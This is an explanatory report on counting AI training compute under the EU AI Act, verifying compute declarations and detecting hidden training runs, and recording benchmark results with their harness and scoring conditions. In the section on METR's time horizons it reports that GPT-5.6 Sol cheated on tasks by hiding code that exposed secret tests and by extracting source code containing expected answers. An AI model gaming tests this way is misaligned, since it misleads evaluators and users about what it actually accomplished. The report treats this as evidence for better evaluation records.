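The European Commission counts the 4 × 10²⁴ only if the text isn't publicly accessible. If the developer had downloaded the same text from a public website, its total would have stayed at 6.3 × 10²⁴, even though the model would have learned the same things. The Commission leaves out the compute behind public synthetic text because developers may be unable to tell that text from other public text.

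The compute used to generate discarded text also counts. If the developer kept only half of what the larger model generated, generating all of it took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total rises to 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that bought the text from another company may not know how much the seller discarded, or even how many parameters the seller's model has.

Erben and colleagues would instead count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Text that another model wrote in advance meets neither condition, because other developers could reuse it, so the example would stay below the threshold. This rule is easier to apply, but a developer could move a lot of computation into a second model without declaring it. The AI Act's recitals also include synthetic data generation in the total, so the Commission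 could not easily have left it out.

The guidelines also give "training compute" two meanings. When a developer checks whether a model exceeds 10²⁵, the term covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. For models below that level, it covers only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. The example developer therefore needs both figures, 1.03 × 10²⁵ to compare with the 10²⁵ threshold and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the weight updates alone.

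### Reinforcement learning, failed runs and borrowed weights

The table shows how the Commission treats other kinds of computation when it tests a model against the higher line.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own pre-training and fine-tuning | yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer combines | yes |
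| Training the larger model in distillation | no |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | no |
| Experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | no |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | no |

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, software scores them, and the developer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers can take more computation than training on them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ to train on it, so a count of the training step alone would miss more than 99% of the computation.

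If the example model generated 2 trillion tokens of answers and trained on a tenth of them, generation would take 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP and training 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures should count, because the answers are presumably private synthetic data under the guidelines. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. That compute should probably count under the Commission's general rule, which includes whatever contributed to the model's capabilities.

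After a failed run, the chip logs show more compute than the declaration. If the developer's first attempt failed after 3 trillion tokens and training restarted from random weights, the logs would show about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which 1.3 × 10²⁴ did not contribute to the final model. If the developer instead resumed from weights saved during the first attempt, the compute used to produce those weights would count toward the declared total.

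The training FLOP field leaves out experiments, which account for a lot of computation. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments, rather than for training runs or serving users. The field is therefore a poor measure of the cost of developing a model.

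In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The example developer has to count the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the 400-billion-parameter model used to write the text, but not the FLOP used to train that model, even though the text is useful largely because of that training. If the larger model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor could see this reliance on earlier training if the declaration named the larger model.

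If the developer merged two models by averaging their weights, and each had taken 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the result would count as 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Erben and colleagues note that capabilities don't rise in proportion. Some developers instead split a single run into branches near the end and merge them. If two branches shared their first 14 trillion tokens and then trained on another trillion each, counting the shared part once would give a total of 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines don't explain how to count shared training, so the declaration should show where the branches split.

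### Fine-tuning by another firm

The compute the developer uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward the model's total. Another firm that fine-tunes the model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's guide to what counts as significant is a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train on 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of medical letters would take the hospital 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below that level.

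A firm that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed limit, which is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Firms like the shop don't receive the training compute through the EU's documentation form. If the example model is below the systemic-risk line and the shop can't estimate the model's compute, the shop's limit falls from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²². The shop would then reach its limit after 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

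### Fields that make two totals comparable

A single number can't show which of these choices a developer made. A more useful entry for the example model would list the stages separately:

```json
{
  "trainingCompute": {
    "countingRules": "European Commission, July 2025",
    "weightUpdatesOnly": 6.3e24,
    "cumulative": 1.03e25,
    "errorPercent": 30,
    "stages": [
      { "name": "pre-training",
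        "flop": 6.3e24,
        "method": "architecture",
        "activeParameters": 70e9,
        "tokens": 15e12,
        "precision": "16-bit" },
      { "name": "writing synthetic text",
        "flop": 4.0e24,
        "method": "architecture",
        "activeParameters": 400e9,
        "tokens": 5e12,
        "precision": "16-bit",
        "publicData": false }
    ],
    "hardwareCheck": {
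      "stage": "pre-training",
      "chips": 16000,
      "seconds": 995000,
      "peakFlopPerSecond": 989e12,
      "utilisation": 0.4,
      "utilisationSource": "measured"
    },
    "excluded": ["failed experiments", "evaluations"]
  }
}
```

Audit software can recalculate each stage's compute from its inputs and compare the pre-training figure with the hardware estimate. It can also apply different counting rules to the same file, such as leaving out the synthetic text to follow Erben and colleagues, or adding up only the stages that a US law covers. An auditor would still need outside evidence that the inputs are true and that no stage is missing.

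The schema should store the unrounded total. If a model's total of 1.03 × 10²⁵ is rounded to two significant figures, it becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵, and a search for values greater than 10²⁵ would miss the model.

Small stages matter most when a total is close to a threshold. Erben and colleagues would reduce paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. That would make little difference to a model at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. But if the true total were 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the developer left out 18% of it, the declared figure would be 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below 10²⁵. The schema could require developers to count every stage when the total is within a factor of two of a threshold.

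### How well compute tracks capability

Regulators use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training a model, whereas testing requires a trained model. More compute also tends to produce better models. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Compute is a less reliable predictor of average scores across many tests, and a poor predictor of performance on a single task. In one experiment they describe, extra training that used about 2% of a small model's original training compute raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%.

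OpenAI's GPT-5 is a more striking exception. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A compute threshold set between the two would have applied only to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

Epoch AI attributes this to better post-training, the stages that follow pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one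 with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

The comparison covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI's figures are uncertain estimates. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. The gap could also narrow under the Commission's rules if a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data.

Evidence from other models also suggests that compute is at best a rough guide to capability. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while some that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform their rivals. A hundredfold difference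 in compute probably still indicates a large difference in capability, at least between models of the same generation, but a twofold difference is weak evidence that one model is more capable.

A breakdown of compute by training stage would help an auditor. If two models each took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but one developer used 1% of that for reinforcement learning and the other used 20%, the second model may well be better at reasoning. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. For Meta's earlier Llama 3 405B, they estimate that one form of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

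The right level for a threshold also changes over time. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more models cross a fixed threshold each year, and regulators can examine only a limited number of them. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so that the Commission can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

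According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without amending the AI Act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. If developers declare the compute used in each training stage, regulators can apply a new threshold to existing files. They couldn't do this if the files recorded only whether a model was above or below 10²⁵ FLOP.

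## Checking a compute declaration and finding undeclared training

The example developer could fill in its compute entry correctly and still have trained a second model that it never declared. An auditor therefore has to test whether a declared total is true and, separately, look for training that no declaration covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND on how rival states could check each other's promises about AI, divides the problem in the same way.

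Both checks have to work, because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the method that is less likely to be caught. If an auditor would catch 95% of false totals but only 20% of undeclared runs, the developer would report the correct total for its known model and hide the training run for another.

### Comparing estimates from different sources

An auditor can compare the declared 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with other traces of the training run. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100 chips needed 995,000 seconds to do that much computation, a total of 4.4 million chip-hours. For each figure in the table, the last column shows how far the true total could exceed the declared one before an auditor could detect the excess from that figure.

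| Evidence | Figure for the example | Outside source | Largest total that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | the weights, for the parameters only | no limit, if the developer understates the tokens |
| Chip-hours | 4.4 million | data-centre owner | 2.5 times the declared total |
| Electricity | 5 million kilowatt-hours | electricity supplier | 2.5 times, or 5 if the chips might be twice as efficient as declared |
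| Cloud bill | $8.8 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | cloud company | 2.5 times, or 5 if the developer might have paid half price |

The factor of 2.5 comes from the chips' peak speed. At 100% utilisation instead of 40%, they would have performed 1.57 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the maximum possible. An auditor therefore can't tell from chip-hours alone whether the model stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing it would have taken 64% utilisation, which is high for a large run, so the auditor could reasonably ask for the utilisation logs.

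Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This test is too lenient near a threshold. A developer that used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 6.3 × 10²⁴ would be off by only a factor of four, yet would escape all the duties that apply above 10²⁵.

The comparison works only if the figures come from different parties, because a developer that halved the tokens, the chip-hours and the electricity together would still have a consistent declaration. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect this fraud. Checking them against a cloud company's invoice would, unless the developer owned the cloud company or had split the work between several cloud companies. An electricity meter is less useful because it usually covers a whole building,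 including experiments and other customers' work.

A regulator could also estimate training compute from test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. The method needs no secret information, but better training methods can produce the same high score as extra compute.

### Re-running parts of a training run

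Stronger evidence comes from repeating some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a method for a developer that needs to prove that a stolen model is its own. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. It also records the settings and which data it used at each step, with hashes of the data. The verifier then:

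1. tests whether the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights
2. measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints
3. picks the largest moves, because a forger who has invented some checkpoints will probably need a big jump to connect them
4. retrains from the earlier checkpoint of each chosen pair on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one.

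Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same results, because chips introduce tiny differences that grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image-recognition model, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave 0.955, which is almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. The verifier therefore has to check short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

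Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data kept the error well below 1, and developers often save that many. But each segment between checkpoints is then a full pass, so a verifier who checked one segment per pass would repeat the entire run. To repeat only a tenth of it, the verifier would need about ten checkpoints per pass, so reducing the verifier's computation requires more storage.

For the example model, a checkpoint would take up about 840 gigabytes, including the extra values that training software keeps for each weight. A thousand checkpoints would take up 840 terabytes and divide the run into segments of 15 billion tokens. A verifier with 160 H100s, a hundredth of the developer's chips, could repeat ten segments in 11.5 days. If the developer had faked a tenth of the segments, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one fake, and 44 checks would have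 a 99% chance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that later researchers found ways to forge these records. The method was also designed to catch someone who steals a model and claims to have trained it, rather than a developer who hides training to avoid a compute threshold. The developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training.

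### Testing which data produced the weights

Choi and colleagues call their answer proof-of-training-data. The developer again hands over its data, code and checkpoints, but it must also derive the starting weights and the order of training from the data. Its software hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number the developer chooses, and hashes the result to produce a seed. A public program turns the seed into starting weights and a shuffled order. Changing one comma in the dataset would change the whole order, so the developer can't practically search for a more innocent-looking dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

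The verifier then checks whether the model learned from the declared texts at the declared time. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this by subtracting the model's prediction error on a text from its average error on texts held out of training. For honestly declared data, the difference tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text and then fade. If the developer listed a text but never used it, the difference does not jump.

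The verifier can also use this to estimate how much declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that 10% of the held-out texts fall below it. If the developer had skipped every text in a segment, about 10% of those texts would fall below the threshold too. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The tests detected two training runs joined together, invented checkpoints placed between two real ones, and segments where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. Further experiments on models with up to a billion parameters suggested that the memory effect gets stronger as models grow, though it seems weaker near the end of training.

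Hidden extra data matters most for a compute audit, but the memory test can't find it because the verifier doesn't have the hidden texts. The extra training does, however, move the weights further. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment, the distance between checkpoints rose noticeably, and retraining the segment on the declared data gave different weights. If the example developer had hidden 15 trillion tokens evenly across its run, the verifier would have found evidence of them by retraining almost any segment.

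Small additions to a few segments would still go undetected. This is a serious gap for someone looking for a pirated book or a backdoor, but it makes little difference to a compute total, since hiding 1% of the tokens lowers the total by only 1%.

The new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training run if the verifier samples 1% of the data. That would be 8.2 × 10²² FLOP for the example model, or about 15 days on 160 H100s, plus the compute needed to repeat any suspicious segments. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training and the developer can't fix the order in advance. This limitation matters more now that developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of security, so someone may find a way around them.

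### Chips that record what they train

None of these checks helps with an undeclared run, because the verifier has no training record to examine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips themselves keep evidence. Each chip in a large run holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random times, on average about every ten days, the chip's built-in software would pause its work, copy those weights to the owner's storage, and keep a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it. The timing would be random so that the owner couldn't swap in other weights just beforehand.

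Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them. The inspectors would test that record much as they would test a declared one, and would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

The number of inspections depends on the chance *q* that one randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. To catch a run with probability *p*, the inspectors need *n* inspections, where

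*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose inspectors want to catch a secret run the size of the example model, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at a company with 100,000 H100s. They set the legal limit at half that size, because a copy of the weights from the first half of the run wouldn't prove that the company had kept training. The second half would keep 100 chips, or one in a thousand, busy for a year at full speed. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of having saved a copy in any 30-day period. This makes *q* about 0.00095, so inspectors need about 2,400 inspections a year, or 200 a month, for a 90% chance of catching the run.

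A slow run on few chips is the hardest to catch. If the company had used 16,000 of its chips for 11.5 days, as in the example, that month's 200 inspections would include about 32 of those chips. About 14 would hold a copy from the second half, so inspectors would almost certainly catch the company.

The method suits large runs much better than small ones. For the same 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that a limit at the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would require about 24,000 inspections a year. A limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 60. For the whole world, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP. This would require 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked a thousand chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material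 to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so 30 million chips would need about 700.

The scheme has two large gaps. It needs a reliable way to detect forged training records, which Shavit leaves as an open problem. The chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and their software can't easily distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. If 5% of the company's chips were exempt, it could use them to train the example model about ten times a year at 40% utilisation.

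### Registers of chips and checks on their location

To choose chips at random for inspection, inspectors need a list of them. Shavit proposes starting the list at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Each chip would get an entry when it left the plant, and every owner would have to report selling or scrapping it. If a batch disappeared, the last registered owner would have to account for it.

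A simpler register could list data centres. According to Erben and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. It takes about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed. The cluster of 16,000 H100s that trained the example model would have been far too small to report, but in a year at 40% utilisation it could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the order's threshold for a single model.

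A register also has to stay accurate after the chips are sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates verifying where chips are from verifying how known chips are used. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting random samples of chips throughout their lives, with cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. A remote check could use response times. If a chip signs a reply to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This could show that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, but not which building it is in or what it is doing. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key.

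### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies already collect a lot of information about what their customers do, for billing and maintenance. They could also use it for workload classification, which means working out what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. For example, Erben and colleagues say that a customer having tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for a certain length of time suggests a large training run. Measurements from inside the cluster, such as the traffic between chips, would let companies classify jobs more precisely.

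If the example developer rented its chips, the cloud company could report a probable training run of 4.4 million chip-hours. A regulator could compare such reports with the declarations it had received and ask about any run missing from them. It could do this without new hardware or access to the model. This is probably the most practical way to find undeclared runs on rented chips.

The information is too coarse to check compliance with many other rules. Baker and colleagues note that it may be enough to distinguish training from serving customers, but not to show whether the training was of a prohibited kind. A customer could also stay below the reporting level by renting 1,000 chips from each of 16 companies. To make this harder, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their large customers and those customers' owners, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

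European regulators also face the problem that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support its declaration. This would help honest developers prove their compute totals, but a developer hiding a secret training run wouldn't request the records.

### Monitoring a data centre

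Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could be added to existing chips in a data centre whose owner might lie. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. Sensors would measure power use and similar signals. If the declared work should have taken 4.4 million chip-hours but the sensors showed the chips busy for twice as long, the owner would have to explain the difference.

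At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error in the measurements would hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to train the example model twice a year. The strongest taps would also need access to the links between individual chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of that hardware.

Employees could reveal undeclared training that the devices miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A company would have to trust everyone who knew about a secret run, and everyone who built and maintained the data centre, to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential channels, rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. These measures need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen team. Automation may also reduce the number of people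 who know about a run.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Both proposals borrow from arms control. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, just as the same chips can train a harmless or a dangerous model. In each case, inspectors have to find out how someone used the equipment. Baker and colleagues based how they divided the problem on a framework used by the IAEA, whose inspectors also check the design of nuclear facilities for hidden rooms.

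The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and Russia accepted random inspections of its missiles in exchange for inspecting American ones. These precedents also counter the objection that states would never reveal where their computers are. But declarations and inspections weren't enough on their own. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues expect intelligence to play a similar role in AI agreements.

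The comparison is weaker after training ends. Shavit acknowledges that someone can copy a finished model's weights without leaving a trace and run them on ordinary consumer hardware. An inspector who discovers a secret run a month late may find the chips, but can't be sure of finding every copy of the model.

### Secrecy, cost, scattered training and older chips

Proof-of-training-data requires developers to hand over their data and weights, which they would object to doing. Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" that the developer and the verifier have both examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its records. Later, it loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, runs the tests and outputs little more than a pass or a fail. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, and the developer controls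 what leaves the cluster. This seems workable for a few large runs, though the cluster must be able to reproduce training done on the developer's own, possibly unusual, hardware.

The cost depends on how much evidence the verifier wants. To repeat every run in full, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. Checking 1% or 2% of the work is affordable, but the developer also has to store the checkpoints and pause its chips for the snapshots. Monitoring every data-centre chip could take millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest that one sensor per server rack might be enough, though with larger errors.

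Developers can also spread training over many small sites, which makes it harder to find from satellite images or by inspecting suspicious buildings. A chip register would still work, because inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. But if several companies each contributed a few chips to a secret run, inspectors would have to treat the companies as one owner when calculating the sample, which would require many more inspections.

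Older chips are the hardest problem. Hundreds of thousands had been sold by 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find them. About 1,600 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, could train the example model in a year at 40% utilisation. Shavit replies that old chips matter less as the largest runs grow, so the scheme could still detect frontier runs. Taps and sensors can help with old chips whose location is known. Replacing chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

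All these problems get worse as training becomes more efficient. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to give governments time to prepare defences before a given capability spreads, and don't expect it to keep that capability out of reach forever.

### Which methods exist

The table shows how developed each method was, according to sources from 2021 to 2025. Most methods that could find a hidden training run at an uncooperative company existed only as designs.

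| Method | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | usable with information the AI Office can already request |
| Cloud companies' records | collected for billing; no general duty to give them to EU regulators |
| Whistleblower protection | EU law covers reports of AI Act violations |
| Proof-of-learning | working code, tested on small image models |
| Proof-of-training-data | tested on language models of up to a billion parameters |
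| Weight snapshots on chips | design only |
| Worldwide chip register | proposal only |
| Network taps and power sensors for verification | designs with unsolved technical problems |

Some of the components were more developed. Baker and colleagues report that developers had released a limited open-source tool that lets chips sign certificates of how they produced a model. The UK AI Security Institute had also used secure chip features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

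Shavit suggests that companies could start by publishing hashed training records for their large runs and letting others practise checking them. The example developer could do this with little extra work, since it already saves checkpoints. The exercise would show whether the tests work on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it couldn't rule out other training by the developer.

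## Recording capabilities as test results

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so an auditor also wants evidence from tests. The example model has 70 billion parameters wherever it runs, but its skill at law or programming can only be measured by testing, and the score depends on the task, what help the model may use and how its answer is judged. A capability field can therefore hold only a test result and the conditions that produced it.

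The shop's declaration lists "MMLU, 0.80" without saying how the test was run. An MMLU score can depend on this, even though the questions and answers are fixed. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B. The difference came from the harness, the software that controls a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. If the example model's score could shift as much, an auditor who ranked it above a rival with 0.75 might have the order wrong.

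### A minimal record for the example model

A more useful entry for the same score could look like this:

```json
{
  "modelHash": "9f2c…e41b",
  "benchmark": {
    "name": "MMLU",
    "questions": 14042,
    "hash": "b71e…20d4"
  },
  "harness": { "name": "example-harness", "version": "2.3" },
  "tools": [],
  "tokenBudget": 2000,
  "attempts": 1,
  "scoringRule": "share correct; unreadable answers are wrong",
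  "score": 0.80,
  "interval95": [0.793, 0.807],
  "tester": { "name": "example-lab", "role": "developer" },
  "date": "2026-05-14"
}
```

The token budget is the most text the model may produce for each question, including any reasoning before the answer. The interval reflects only the chance involved in which questions are in the exam, which is less than one percentage point either way with 14,042 questions. Another tester using a different harness could still get a score far outside the interval.

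The hash ties the score to particular weights. Without it, a reseller could compress the weights to 4-bit precision, keep the model's name and reuse the 0.80 score, even though the compressed copy might score lower.

The benchmark also needs a hash, because its name doesn't specify exactly which questions were used. Batzner and colleagues repeated fourteen tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, on three models. In one test, their run used different examples from the official run, although both used the same dataset, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows.

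The number of attempts allowed can change a score more than most improvements to a model. A model that solves a programming task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing if the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds.

A model's score depends on the scoring rules, even on a multiple-choice exam. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on MMLU. It scored 51.4% when they counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4% when they left those answers out. Batzner and colleagues report two values of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for the same predictions by Llama 2 7B. The values were 5.47 and 8.79 because one program averaged the error over tokens and the other over words.

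Other conditions can also matter. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware used for its coding tests because infrastructure may affect the scores. A schema with a field for every such detail would be very long, so the record could instead link to the full test log and include the log's hash.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The harness made an even larger difference to a result from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's model in two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of these levels, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

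| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| high | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of letting them run out of space. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

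The two usually quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. When the effort is the same, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". An auditor could not compare scores fairly using a record that named the harness but not the effort.

Leaving out the harness led to comparisons between scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a score of 99.9% without naming the harness in the same sentence. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the figure then spread in comparisons with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this comparison itself. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

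ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, and a declaration should too, as separate records. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, which suits an auditor who wants to compare models. The Provider Adapter is probably closer to what customers get from OpenAI's own products. An auditor can't learn much from either result about a service like the shop's assistant, whose software might keep or discard the model's reasoning. Someone would have to test the model inside the shop's own software.

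### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can affect a test result even more than the harness does. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the tasks on which the model had cheated.

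METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
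| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Each rule is defensible for some purpose. A customer who wants finished work would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what the model could do to a badly secured computer might care more about the successes. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

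METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure. If a declaration had only one number field, the developer would still have to pick one of them, and that choice would determine whether a search for models with horizons above 100 hours returned GPT-5.6 Sol. The record needs the scoring rule and the share of attempts with detected cheating. It should also have a field where the tester can mark a result as unreliable.

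This case also shows why a declaration should record more than the tester's name. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The tester field could also record whether the tester was free to publish an unfavourable result.

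### Formats for evaluation results

The simplest formats record little beyond the score. In CycloneDX, a performance metric has a type, a value, a confidence interval and the part of the data it applies to. The metric is usefully kept in the same component entry as the weights hash, but that entry has no standard fields for the harness, token budget or tester. Hugging Face lets developers list results at the top of a model card, with a task, a dataset, a metric and a value. Either format could hold the example's 0.80, but neither would show an auditor that two such figures came from different harnesses.

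Three other efforts record more of the test conditions. Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log of each run. *Every Eval Ever* is a schema and a public database for results from many sources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, drawn up with advice from 23 experts.

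| Condition | Inspect log | Every Eval Ever | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | name or path | developer and model name | exact version; active safeguards |
| Benchmark | dataset and task settings | name and data source | number and type of questions; how the tester chose any subset |
| Harness, tools, token budget | software versions, steps, tools, limits | harness required; the rest optional | description of how the tester got the best from the model |
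| Attempts | each repetition of a question | optional | number of runs |
| Scoring rule | scorer and any grading model | required | method, graders and their agreement |
| Score and interval | score and standard error | score required; interval optional | average or best score, with uncertainty |
| Tester | no standard field | developer, third party or contributor | no separate criterion |

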